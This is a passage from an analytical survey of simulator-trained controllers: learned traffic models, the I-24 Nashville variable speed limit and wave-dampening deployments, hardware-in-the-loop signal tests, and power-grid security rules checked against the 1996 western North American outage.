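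However, the learned model had an advantage in the comparison because it received current readings from nearby sections throughout the day, while the simulation used such readings only to select a demand pattern. The simulation might have done better if demand had been adjusted continuously, an option the team mention. The researchers work for the simulator's maker, so they have no obvious reason to make the simulator look bad, although the company could also benefit from selling a learned model as an add-on.

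Wiesbaden is the most informative case for accidents because an important bridge at the edge of the modelled area closed at the end of June 2021, after the training data ended. The learned model was still somewhat better overall, but its accuracy varied more between sections and its average error was about the same as the simulation's. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues conclude that it handles changes in demand well but can't make predictions when a change in the road alters how flows on neighbouring sections are related.

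A crash that closes a lane is a change of this kind. A model might learn from the records that two neighbouring sections normally carry similar flows, but this stops being true when a crash blocks the road between them. A simulator can represent the closure directly, although its simulated drivers may respond unrealistically. The simulation's fixed demand made the pandemic hard to model, but fixed demand matters less in the first minutes after a crash, when most drivers are still on their usual routes.

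The team also trained a model on some simulated demand patterns and tested it on others, with good results. They did not test a model trained on simulated data against real measurements, so the study compares a learned model with a simulation rather than a model learned from real data with one learned from simulated data.

### Using both sources

The learning program OSLα has learned from both simulators and historical data. According to *An Integrated and Scalable Platform for Proactive Event-Driven Traffic Management* (2017), it learns weighted logical rules that define traffic congestion, each giving conditions under which congestion begins or ends. The program processes readings in small batches, so it can keep refining the rules as data arrive. In a typical example, the fast lane has an average speed below 25 km/h and an occupancy above 55 per cent.

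*Online Structure Learning for Traffic Management* (Michelioudakis) uses real data from the southern part of Grenoble's ring road, where 19 collection points along 12 kilometres have a sensor in every lane, and synthetic data from a microscopic traffic simulator. In some cases the learned definitions outperformed rules written by human experts. This is a better result than rediscovering the experts' rules, as CLAUDIEN did in Barcelona. But as with nFOIL, success on each data set separately does not show that a definition learned from simulated traffic would work on the ring road.

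Methods that combine simulators with historical records use the records in different ways. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues fitted a simulator to records and then learned from its output. This gives a program more data, but the added data reflect the simulator's assumptions about drivers and contain no new information about the street. Grounded action transformation uses records to correct a simulator's responses during training, but its tests so far have used a second simulator in place of a real street. Dejavu trains in simulation and uses real records only to approve the finished policy. This protects the agency better, but its tests also used simulated benchmarks.

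The combination of simulated and recorded data best supported by evidence from real roads is still the probabilistic network that learned from simulated incidents on SR-91 and then stored a few recorded ones from I-880. Its task is easier than signal control because detecting an incident does not change the traffic. An operator can check afterwards whether an alarm was correct, whereas nobody can observe how long a queue would have been if the signal had been set differently.

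Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues propose starting a simulation from traffic flows estimated from live data. After a crash, the measurements would describe the traffic already on the road, and the simulator would calculate what happens with a lane closed. This would correct the outdated demand estimates that made the simulation inaccurate in Bergen and Sydney, but not errors in how simulated drivers behave around the crash. The study did not test this approach.

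## Simulator-trained controllers on public roads

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained entirely in a simulator began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its first six months of operation, in which it made about 34 million decisions.

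The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning. Electronic signs display the speed limits on 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, spaced about half a mile apart. When traffic ahead is slow, successive signs lower the limit in steps so drivers slow down before they reach the queue.

### Training on seven simulated miles

The team trained the policy in the TransModeler simulator on a seven-mile model of the westbound road, with four lanes and one busy two-lane ramp. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road and about 1,000 per lane on the ramp, or 9,400 in total. If four lanes can carry 8,000 vehicles an hour, a queue of 1,400 builds up. In the second hour, the team halved the main-road traffic so that the queue could clear.

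Eight gantries stood upstream of the ramp. Each had its own controller, but all eight used the same neural network, so the team could later copy it to 67 gantries without training it again. A controller receives five numbers:

- the speed and occupancy at its own sensor, which is usually just beyond the gantry
- the speed and occupancy at the sensor of the next gantry upstream
- the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream.

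The controller at each gantry then chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers choose in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each has access to the limit drivers will see next.

The reward had three parts. The first penalised high speed limits in congested traffic, the second rewarded lowering the limit gradually ahead of a queue, and the third rewarded high limits when the road was clear.

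The team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although drivers who obey also slow down those behind them. This probably made the policy easier to transfer to real roads. When few drivers respond to a limit, the policy's choices hardly affect the traffic it observes next, so it mainly learns to recognise slow traffic. By contrast, a signal controller determines which cars move, so an error in how simulated drivers respond affects everything it learns.

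Before deployment, the team tested the policy in a simulation of all 17 westbound miles, with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different rates of driver compliance. In these tests, traffic flowed better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based algorithm first used on I-24.

### Action masking and safety guards

A US federal manual allows the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when the signs warn of a slowdown. The reward encouraged small steps but did not guarantee them, so the team added action masking, which removes forbidden limits before the controller chooses. If the next sign downstream shows 30 mph, the controller can choose only 30 or 40 mph. The action shielding in Sim2Signal works similarly.

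The other requirements came from the road's operators. The team met them with safety guards, which are fixed checks that override any policy choice that breaks a stated constraint.

| Requirement | What the guard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits must be close to the actual traffic speed | If the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard posts the traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of ten, within the permitted step | The policy chooses 30 while traffic moves at 44 mph, so the sign shows 50, or 40 if the next sign shows 30 |
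| Limits must not exceed the section's maximum | It lowers the limit to the maximum | 70 becomes 55 |
| A single sign must not show a higher limit than both its neighbours | It lowers the limit to the higher of the two neighbouring limits | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

An earlier paper by the same team, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a different formula for the last guard. The formula uses the lower of the two neighbouring limits, so the example would become 30, 30, 50.

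The speed-matching guard makes the system easy to explain to drivers, but the team acknowledge that it rules out holding traffic back well before a bottleneck, which could in principle dissolve a wave of braking. The guard also reduces the risk from the simulator, because a strategy for dissolving waves would depend on how simulated drivers accelerate and brake. This protection is only partial, because the guard does not check choices of 40, 50 or 60.

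### Open-loop testing

From 1 January until the launch, the policy ran in an open-loop test, choosing speed limits from live radar data without displaying them on the signs. The team examined these choices, adjusted the algorithm around the network and tested again until they were satisfied. They then closed the loop by letting the policy control the signs.

Later versions went through similar checks. Each ran on live data for about a month before the team connected it to the state's traffic management software and compared its responses with a checklist. By December 2024 the team had checked 16 releases this way. The traffic management software also checks every limit before posting it.

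The team did not retrain the neural network on data from the road, but it did use live data to refine the rules around the network. Copying the network to another motorway without those rules and months of testing would be riskier than what the team did in Nashville.

An open-loop test can reveal choices that make no sense given real readings, but it can't show how drivers would respond to those choices. If a speed limit of 50 would make drivers brake sharply and cause a queue, that queue wouldn't appear in the live data, because no driver saw the limit.

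The limits of open-loop testing matter more for traffic signals. Suppose a learned controller in such a test chooses green for a side road while the real signal stays red. The cars are still there ten seconds later, so the controller chooses green again. It is soon responding to a queue that it would already have cleared, so the test shows little about how it would manage the junction.

### How far the road differed from the simulator

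The team measured the difference between simulated and real readings with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values in one data set must move to match the other. If three simulated speeds are 30, 50 and 60 mph and three real ones are 40, 50 and 70 mph, the smallest total movement shifts the first and last values by 10 mph each, so the distance is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 mph. The team applied the same idea to whole observations, after rescaling each value to between 0 and 1.

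The comparison used 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and each of ten westbound peak periods. The simulation runs closely resembled one another, while the real days differed more. This suggests that rerunning the simulator with new random numbers produced much less variety than ordinary day-to-day changes. The distances between simulated and real data were larger than those within either group.

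Zhang and colleagues show these distances only as shades in a heatmap, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. They also compared the road with the 17-mile test simulation instead of the seven-mile training scenario, so the road's difference from the policy's training data could be larger or smaller than the one shown.

The Wasserstein distance, like the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, measures only how much the readings differ, so it cannot show whether the same limits would be right in both places.

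The team cite the low rate of guard interventions as evidence that the policy handled the shift. The table shows the share of decisions that a guard changed in the first six months, on gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum.

| Direction | Whole day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Eastbound | 2.4% | 13.5% |

With the other gantries included, the guards changed 18.7 per cent of westbound and 12.6 per cent of eastbound decisions. Most of these changes were harmless. The policy had learned to set a limit of 70 on an empty road, and a guard corrected this every time on sections with a lower maximum.

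The daily figures are low mostly because they include quiet hours, when choosing 70 is easy. If the peak lasts four hours, it is a sixth of the day but accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the westbound overrides and more than 90 per cent of the eastbound ones. An agency considering a similar system should therefore look at the peak figure of 13.5 per cent, because the limits matter most in heavy traffic.

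The low override rate shows that the policy mostly met the operators' requirements on real data, which is useful, but it does not show that the policy gave good warnings. The rate leaves out choices that the action mask prevented, because the team counted masking as part of the policy. The guards also might not change a permitted but bad speed limit, such as 60 just before a stationary queue.

### Response to crashes and other unusual events

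The team marked by hand the start, end and location of 546 non-recurrent congestion events in the radar data from 1 January to 20 June 2024. The policy lowered the speed limit less than a minute after an event began on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the earlier rule-based algorithm. The reported reduction of 75 per cent implies a mean of about half a minute. The traffic management centre also recorded 337 of the events, and its reports came on average more than nine minutes after the start.

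The policy was trained only on a queue caused by a busy ramp, but it responded quickly to crashes, probably because it did not need to recognise them. It received only speeds and occupancies from two nearby sensors and the limit on the next sign. A stationary queue behind a crash produces much the same values as one behind a ramp, and in both cases the right response is to slow approaching drivers. The decision trees from the Barcelona simulations had a harder task, since they had to tell accidents from ordinary congestion.

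The simulated hours of growing and shrinking queues also gave the network examples of free, slowing, stationary and recovering traffic. Crash queues can grow faster than these, but probably not too fast for the signs to keep up. If a crash closes every lane while 1,850 vehicles per lane arrive each hour at 65 mph, the moving traffic contains about 28 vehicles per lane per mile. If the stationary queue contains 200 per lane per mile, its tail moves back at 1,850 ÷ (200 − 28), or about 11 mph. The tail takes nearly three minutes to travel from one gantry to the next, and the signs can change every 30 seconds.

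The policy's simple inputs also limit how it can respond to a crash. It cannot identify the blocked lane, choose a diversion or call an ambulance. A controller designed to predict how many vehicles would get past the crash would again depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved there.

The response times also understate the actual delay because, as on I-880, the recorded start comes from the sensor data. A queue growing at 11 mph can take more than a minute and a half to reach a sensor 0.3 miles away. This does not affect the comparison with the rule-based algorithm, because both used the same starting times.

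The comparison with the traffic management centre is less fair, because an operator who records an event has usually found out what happened, while the policy lowers the limit for any slow traffic, including the ordinary morning queue. Some operators have nevertheless begun using the signs to detect incidents, checking nearby cameras when limits fall at an unusual time or place. This works because the operators distinguish incidents from ordinary congestion, which the policy was never trained to do.

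### Warnings scored by radar and by camera

A fast response is of little use if drivers still meet slow traffic without warning, so the team reconstructed the journeys of virtual vehicles from speed data to check whether they would have been warned. A vehicle needed a warning if its speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, and the warning counted as successful if the first gantry showed 30 mph as the vehicle passed. A warning was false if a gantry showed 30 mph but the vehicle's speed stayed above 40 mph.

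The team had two sources of speed data. Radar sensors about 0.3 miles apart report average speeds every 30 seconds. On about four miles of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles track individual vehicles, and the team used their data to calculate speeds at intervals of 4 seconds and 0.02 miles. The tests covered seven westbound gantries from 6 to 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

| Algorithm | Data used to choose limits | Data used for scoring | Needed warnings given | False warnings |
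|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, separate limit for each lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The first two rows use the same algorithm with the same limits, but the share of missed warnings rises from 2.0 per cent when scored on radar data to 11.4 per cent when scored on camera data. The policy and the radar-based score both use radar averages, which do not show short periods of slow traffic. If cars brake to 20 mph for a few seconds between sensors, the average may stay above 30 mph, so the policy gives no warning and the radar-based score does not count one as missing. The averaging also explains why the rate of false warnings is lower on camera data, since some warnings that looked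 false on radar data were correct for a brief slowdown.

Most roads have no such cameras. An agency that can evaluate a controller only with the controller's own sensors may well get a figure like 98 per cent and have no way to discover that it is too high.

The learned algorithm still did much better than the rule-based one when scored on the same camera data. It missed fewer than half as many warnings, with nearly the same rate of false ones. This is the best evidence that the policy itself was worth deploying. A minor weakness is that the rule-based algorithm ran open-loop during the test, so the traffic it received had already responded to the learned algorithm's limits.

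The result measures the network, the mask and the guards together. The team did not report how well the mask and the speed-matching guard would have done without the network, when they would simply post the actual traffic speed in steps of 10 mph. That comparison would take little work on recorded data and would show how much the network contributed. The reported test also left out the eastbound afternoon peak, when the guards intervened most often.

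Replacing radar speeds with averaged camera speeds also raised the share of needed warnings given, from 88.6 to 94.0 per cent with the same policy. Roughly half of the missed warnings on this road were therefore due to coarse sensor data rather than to errors the policy had learned in the simulator. The signs never displayed the camera-based limits, so this gain is still hypothetical.

### The reported 26 per cent fall in crashes

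Zhang and colleagues state that the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent and the rate of secondary crashes by 50 per cent. They compared the years before and after 20 June 2023, when variable speed limits first went live under the rule-based algorithm. For each crash in the second year, they checked whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit. For crashes in the first year, they ran the algorithm on old radar data to work out whether the sign would have shown one.

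| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reduced, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limit at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26 per cent figure does not appear in this comparison and seems to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. Total crashes hardly changed, at 42.0 a month before and 42.3 after. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 or 6 per cent.

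The second row can arguably serve as a comparison group, because limits at their maximum give drivers no warning. If crashes in slow traffic would otherwise have risen by 12 per cent, as crashes in the second row did, the reduction would be 1 − (15.8 ÷ 18.4) ÷ (26.5 ÷ 23.6), or about 24 per cent. But with roughly 190 to 320 crashes in each group per year, the 95 per cent confidence interval from chance alone is about 2 to 41 per cent. The assumption is also doubtful, because crashes in queues and crashes on a clear road have different causes.

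Secondary crashes fell from about 86 to 43 a year, a drop too large to be likely by chance. The drop fits the signs' purpose of slowing drivers before they reach a queue. But the corridor project also includes signs that close blocked lanes, and these may have helped.

None of these figures isolates the effect of training in a simulator. They compare a year without variable limits to a year in which the rule-based algorithm controlled the signs for the first eight and a half months and the learned policy for only the last three and a half. Other roads have had safety gains without a learned policy. The team's earlier paper cites a Belgian study that found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes after the introduction of variable limits, most of which follow hand-written rules.

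A fair test would alternate the two algorithms, for instance week by week. But if the learned policy reduced crashes by 14 per cent, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 690 crashes under each algorithm. At 16 relevant crashes a month, this would take about seven years. Warnings are far more frequent than crashes, so they will probably remain the more useful measure for comparing algorithms, even though the public cares about crashes.

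### One hundred cars trained on recorded drives

Before the speed-limit policy, another learned controller ran on the same road. In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into morning traffic on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently, so the cars behind it have less reason to brake.

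Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, trained the controller with a mixture of recorded and simulated driving. They had recorded speeds and gaps from a car driven on I-24 in all kinds of traffic. In training, the first vehicle repeated one of these drives, and a controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The simulator had only one lane.

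This design avoids modelling and calibrating the whole motorway. The waves that reach the controlled car come from recorded traffic, and only the response of the cars behind it depends on a model of drivers. The design suits this task because drivers react mainly to the vehicle in front, so the recorded car would have driven much the same whatever happened behind it. A signal controller could not learn from such replays, because its choices affect when every vehicle moves.

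A single-lane simulation does not account for the possibility that other drivers will move into a large gap. The team therefore added a data-based model of lane changes to check how well the controllers handled them.

The first two versions caused crashes that were acceptable only in a simulator. The reward for version one consisted entirely of penalties for fuel use and strong acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. For example, if each step loses 0.5 points, a full drive of 1,000 steps scores −500, while a crash after ten steps scores −5. Version two gave a point for every step, but crashes continued and most controllers increased fuel consumption. Version three counted the fuel used by all 25 vehicles and trained over longer periods, and the crashes stopped. Its cars still kept the largest gap they were allowed, so version four added a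 small penalty for large gaps.

Versions one to four chose the car's acceleration directly. A fixed check made the car brake if a deliberately cautious calculation showed it might hit the vehicle ahead within six seconds. The reward penalised the policy whenever the check intervened, so that the policy would not learn to rely on it. The I-24 speed-limit policy was trained without such a penalty because its developers added its guards after training.

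On the road, the policy adjusted only the speed and gap settings of each car's adaptive cruise control, which kept its factory safety functions. This less direct control gave the policy less influence over each car, but it let the team use the policy on nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

The deployed controller combined two policies. In simulated traffic with a stop-and-go wave and 4 per cent of vehicles controlled, the low-speed policy raised average fuel economy from 37.9 to between 46.5 and 49.4 miles per gallon. On a clear road, however, it slowed traffic from 72 mph to about 50. The team therefore used it only below 60 mph and trained a second policy for higher speeds, which left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

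Before the main test, the team checked that the converted network, running in the car's software, gave the same outputs as the original network. They then found and fixed many more bugs on test drives. Some of the fixes became features, such as a check that activated the controller only when the car was heading west, the direction of the morning congestion. These bugs arose in the connection between the policy and the car, so a better traffic simulator would not have revealed them.

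### Traffic signals and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Learned traffic signals are further from routine use than these motorway systems. Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in 2026 that several challenges remain before such controllers are ready for real roads. They also note that researchers often compare learned controllers mainly with fixed timetables, although actuated control is the usual practice. Some published improvements would therefore probably be smaller against the signals cities already have. LemgoRL (2021), a tool that Al Rafi and colleagues cite, trains controllers in a simulation based on a real-world scenario.

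*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies two further obstacles. Controllers must cope with demand outside their training set, and they should not need complete retraining for every new road network. Sharing one neural network among all junctions may help with the second problem, as it did for the gantries on I-24. But motorway gantries resemble each other much more than city junctions do, so the I-24 result is weak evidence that sharing would work for traffic signals.

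Hardware is a separate obstacle. Ordinary simulations leave out the signal controller, the device in a roadside cabinet that normally runs timing plans. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device controls simulated traffic, so the test includes its actual timing, rejected commands and faults.

Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected a commercial signal controller in a laboratory to a SUMO model of one four-way junction. Their software sits between the control algorithm and the device:

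1. The algorithm chooses a phase, decides whether to keep the current one, or sets the length of the next green.
2. The software translates this choice into a standard command and checks that the two requested movements do not conflict.
3. The device runs yellow and red clearance before it shows the new green.
4. The software asks the device for its state ten times a second and rejects new commands until the change is complete.
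5. If the change takes more than ten seconds, or communication repeatedly fails, the software stops sending commands until another program starts a recovery.

On a street, the signal would need something to fall back on after the last step, such as an ordinary timetable.

The software added less than a millisecond on average before sending a command, but the team cautions that this is not the full delay. A phase change took about 5.2 seconds, mostly because of 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red. An algorithm that changed the phase at every ten-second decision would leave the lights green less than half the time. A simulator in which lights change instantly would greatly overstate such an algorithm's performance.

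The conflict check shows how easily errors enter this layer. According to the paper, a 1 in its table marks two movements that must not have green together, but the printed table has a 1 for all four pairs that had green together in the test, so the meaning of the entries appears to be reversed. The tests worked, so the software is probably correct, but an engineer who copied the printed table would block the permitted pairs and allow forbidden ones.

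Zhang and colleagues call their system the first of its kind for algorithms that choose phases as traffic changes. That claim is doubtful, since MnDOT's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) describes a similar test with another commercial device. That test used a version of MaxPressure, the hand-written rule that Al Rafi and colleagues included in their benchmark. According to the Minnesota report, researchers had tested the method extensively in simulation, but nobody had yet tried it on actual signals in the United States, so even a rule that engineers can read is evidently slow to move from simulator to street.

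Neither test involved real drivers or detectors. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can remove the mismatch in actions, which Sim2Signal found to be among the easiest to handle. The report on the 2026 test does not say how a learned policy performed on the device, so the test helps prepare for a field trial but gives no evidence of how one would turn out.

### Which deployments reach publication

A system has usually passed many tests before anyone publishes a paper about its deployment. On I-24, the team revised the algorithm until its open-loop behaviour satisfied them. If it had not, the signs would have kept the old algorithm, and there might have been no paper. Agencies also have little reason to publicise a controller that they soon switched off because of complaints.

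Selective publication can make simulator-trained controllers look much more successful than they are. Suppose 20 agencies try one and it works for five of them. If all five successes but only three of the 15 failures lead to papers, five of the eight published trials are successes. A reader of those papers would estimate the success rate at 63 per cent, when it is actually 25 per cent.

Published cases also tend to come from favourable places. Interstate 24's radar sensors were recently upgraded, and engineers calibrated them by hand. The road also has 276 research cameras, and a university team monitored the system for months. The Nashville software fills in missing values before the policy receives them, but the team do not report how the warning rate changes as more sensors fail. An agency with as many broken sensors as Barcelona had could test this by deleting some of the recorded readings.

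The people who built the I-24 system also evaluated it. They reported the gap between their radar and camera scores, even though it weakened their headline result, and published the algorithm with data from one typical morning peak. Outsiders can use these to reproduce the policy's decisions, but checking the claims about crashes or unusual events would require the complete logs and incident records.

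Agencies could reduce selective reporting by announcing trials before they start and stating which measures they will report. Open-loop tests would be a good place to start, because they pose no risk to drivers and produce results even for controllers that never go live. A record of rejected controllers and the reasons for rejecting them would show how often simulator training fails at this stage, which can't be learned from successful deployments alone.

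## Power grids: operating rules drawn from simulated disturbances

Grid operators also need decision rules for rare events, and they have even fewer real examples than road agencies. A busy motorway has crashes every month, but a region may go decades without a blackout, and operators can't cause one to collect data. Most of what they know about large failures before one happens therefore comes from simulation.

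### Secure and insecure operating states

The operating state of a grid at a given moment consists of the output of each power plant, the demand in each area, the flow on each line and the voltage at each substation. If a line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may overload. Voltages may also drop, and generators in different regions may start to swing against each other. A state is secure if the grid would survive every failure on an agreed list, usually the loss of any single line or generator.

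Engineers check this with a simulator that computes how generators, their automatic controls and customers' demand respond in the seconds after a failure. If each simulation takes 10 seconds to run, one computer needs almost three hours to check 1,000 failures, and demand has changed by then. A rule learned in advance from many such simulations can classify the current state immediately.

Historical data are less useful here than in accident detection. A grid's records contain many operating states but rarely show whether a state was secure, because the relevant failure usually did not happen at that moment. The simulator therefore has to label even the states taken from the records. If it computes the grid's response wrongly, some labels will be wrong, which is a case of concept shift.

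### Learning a decision tree from simulated failures

Wehenkel and Pavella (1994), in *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method*, studied this approach on the French extra-high-voltage grid. They built decision trees offline that use the state before a failure to predict how the grid would behave after it. *Machine learning approaches to power system security assessment* (1997) describes a broader framework that can also produce if-then rules and neural networks. The method works roughly as follows:

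1. The developer draws many operating states, varying demand, the output of power plants and the lines in service.
2. A simulator computes what would happen in each state if, for example, a particular line failed. Several computers can share this work because the runs are independent.
3. The developer labels each state secure or insecure by a fixed criterion, such as whether the voltages recover.
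4. A learning program fits a rule to the labelled states, using only readings from before the failure, and the developer tests it on other simulated states.
5. The control room applies the rule to live measurements.

A tree for the loss of one north-south line might first test whether the southward flow is below 3,500 MW. If it is, the state is secure. Otherwise, the tree tests whether at least eight generators are running near the southern end, where they can support the voltage. If fewer than eight are running, the state is insecure. An operator can read two remedies from this tree: reduce the flow or start another generator.

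If the tree wrongly classifies a state as insecure, the operator pays for more expensive generation for a few hours, but if it wrongly classifies a state as secure, the next failure may cause a blackout. In *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues therefore take the very different costs of these errors into account when choosing between trees.

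Suppose tree A misses 2 per cent of insecure states and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of secure ones, while tree B misses 0.5 per cent and raises a false alarm in 12 per cent. If 100 of 10,000 states are insecure, A makes 2 misses and 495 false alarms on average, and B makes 0.5 misses and 1,188 false alarms. Tree B is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 460 times as much as a false alarm, which is probably true when the tree guards against a large blackout.

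### Historical states and states near the boundary

Historical grid data contain very few abnormal situations because operators try to keep the grid secure. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018) concludes that this makes the data insufficient for security assessment, and proposes a method for generating states near the security boundary, where a small change can make a secure state insecure.

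A simplified example shows why states near the security limit matter. Suppose security depends only on the flow through one corridor, and the true limit is 3,900 MW. In the records, the highest flow in a secure state is 3,700 MW and the lowest in an insecure state is 4,500 MW. A decision tree trained on these records will probably put its threshold halfway, at 4,100 MW, and wrongly classify states between 3,900 and 4,100 MW as secure. A developer could narrow the gap by simulating the flow at its midpoint, keeping the half that contains the limit, and repeating. Six runs would shrink the gap from 800 MW to 12.5 MW.

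In a real grid, security depends on hundreds of quantities, so the boundary is much harder to find. The method in the 2018 paper uses an algorithm called Directed Walks, which can run in parallel on many computers. The paper reports that the method found up to 100 per cent of the operating points around the boundary and was at least 10 to 20 times faster than importance sampling. The best-case figure of 100 per cent measures how completely the method covers the simulator's boundary, not how often a rule learned from the data is right.

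The usual accuracy score can hide the benefit of such data. If flows between 3,900 and 4,100 MW occur in 0.2 per cent of hours, the tree with the wrong threshold still classifies 99.8 per cent of historical states correctly. But it misclassifies about 18 hours a year, all with heavy flows. On a test set spread evenly between 3,700 and 4,100 MW, the same tree would score only 50 per cent. Comparing accuracy figures from two studies is therefore of little use unless their test states come from the same distribution.

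Many generated states may never occur in practice, and how to handle this is still under study. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (2025), which examines the role of the security boundary, cites earlier work on balancing historically relevant conditions with rare but feasible ones. A sensible compromise is to learn the threshold from generated states and use historical ones to estimate how often the rule will be wrong.

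A better search locates the simulator's boundary more precisely, but the real grid's boundary may lie elsewhere. Recorded disturbances are the best evidence of where it lies, though they need careful interpretation. When a grid collapses unexpectedly, the simulator may have computed the response wrongly, planners may never have simulated that disturbance, or equipment may have departed from its specification. Running more scenarios in the same simulator helps only if planners had not simulated the disturbance.

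### The western North American outage of 10 August 1996

On a hot Saturday afternoon in 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. Large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the Pacific Northwest to California, and several high-voltage lines were already out of service. At 15:42 another line, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged towards a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later a relay failure disconnected a smaller line, and an overloaded line sagged into a tree. Faulty protection equipment then began shutting down 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant, one after another. Power began to swing between north and south, and 75 seconds later the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

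In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated this sequence of failures using the standard data from the region's utilities. The simulated grid remained stable.

The clearest error was in damping, which measures how fast the swings die out. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers from the consultancy Powertech Labs put damping in the standard model at 8.1 per cent, at which each swing is about 40 per cent smaller than the one before. The recordings show damping falling from about zero, at which the swings stay the same size, to −7.62 per cent, at which each swing is about 62 per cent larger than the last.

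The standard model also missed the slow decline in voltage, and its frequency dip after the McNary failures was only 60 per cent as deep as the real one. Kosterev and colleagues made five changes:

- They replaced a simple model of the direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles with a detailed one. In the recordings, this line had joined in the swings, while in the standard model it carried constant power.
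- They added automatic generation control, which changes the output of power plants to restore frequency. Simulations of this kind usually leave it out.
- They stopped large steam plants from raising their output as soon as frequency fell, since real boilers can take minutes to respond.
- They represented how hydroelectric and other plants along the lower Columbia River actually controlled voltage that day.
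- They modelled part of the demand as electric motors, because many customers were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

Without the last change, the simulated swings were still more damped than the real ones, because the standard model assumed that customers in the Northwest and Canada drew a constant current. If voltage falls by 5 per cent, such customers use 5 per cent less power, which relieves the grid. Motors do not provide the same relief. The table compares the recordings with the revised model.

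| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping of the swings | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, about 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

This is strong evidence that the standard simulator was wrong, because the team gave it the equipment failures at McNary and the unusual combination of outages as inputs, and it still predicted that the grid would hold. Those failures and outages also contributed to the blackout, and the real grid might well have survived without them.

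The paper does not describe any learned rule in use that day, so the outage is evidence only about the simulator. But it suggests that a decision tree trained on the standard model would have learned from examples in which states like this one were labelled secure, and that a better search near the boundary would not have corrected those labels.

### Two explanations for the same recording

The engineers at Powertech Labs disputed which changes mattered. They reproduced the growing swings mainly by changing how demand responds to voltage, without modelling motors. They thought the direct-current line and automatic generation control affected the swings but were not the fundamental cause. They found that adjusting stabilisers at three power plants in southern California would have prevented the instability, while adding a capacitor at the John Day substation changed damping only from −3.2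 to −2.7 per cent.

Kosterev and colleagues replied that Powertech had chosen its demand model to produce negative damping, without regard to what customers were running. Their own studies indicated that capacitors at three sites, including John Day, could have prevented the outage.

Kosterev and colleagues make the better case for realism, because they gave a physical reason for each change and matched voltages, frequency and the behavior of the direct-current line as well as damping. Still, they changed the demand model last, when the simulated damping was too high, and they fitted everything to data from one afternoon. Their warning that a good fit for one condition may not suit others applies to their own model. John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked whether the model could reproduce recorded generator failures at Palo Verde in Arizona, which would have been a more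 independent test.

Two simulators can both reproduce a blackout and still place the security boundary differently. A decision tree trained on one might depend mainly on voltage support in the north, while a tree trained on the other might depend mainly on stabilisers in the south. A simulator must therefore be able to reproduce a recorded disturbance, but reproducing one is only weak evidence that rules learned from the simulator will hold for other disturbances.

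Hauer's measurements suggest a check that does not rely on a simulator. Damping was 8.4 per cent on the morning of the outage, 3.7 per cent after a line failed at 14:52 and 3.5 per cent after the failure at 15:42. The standard model gave 8.1 per cent for the afternoon, which was close to the morning measurement. Like traffic models calibrated on ordinary days, a simulator can be about right in normal conditions and badly wrong in the conditions that precede a failure.

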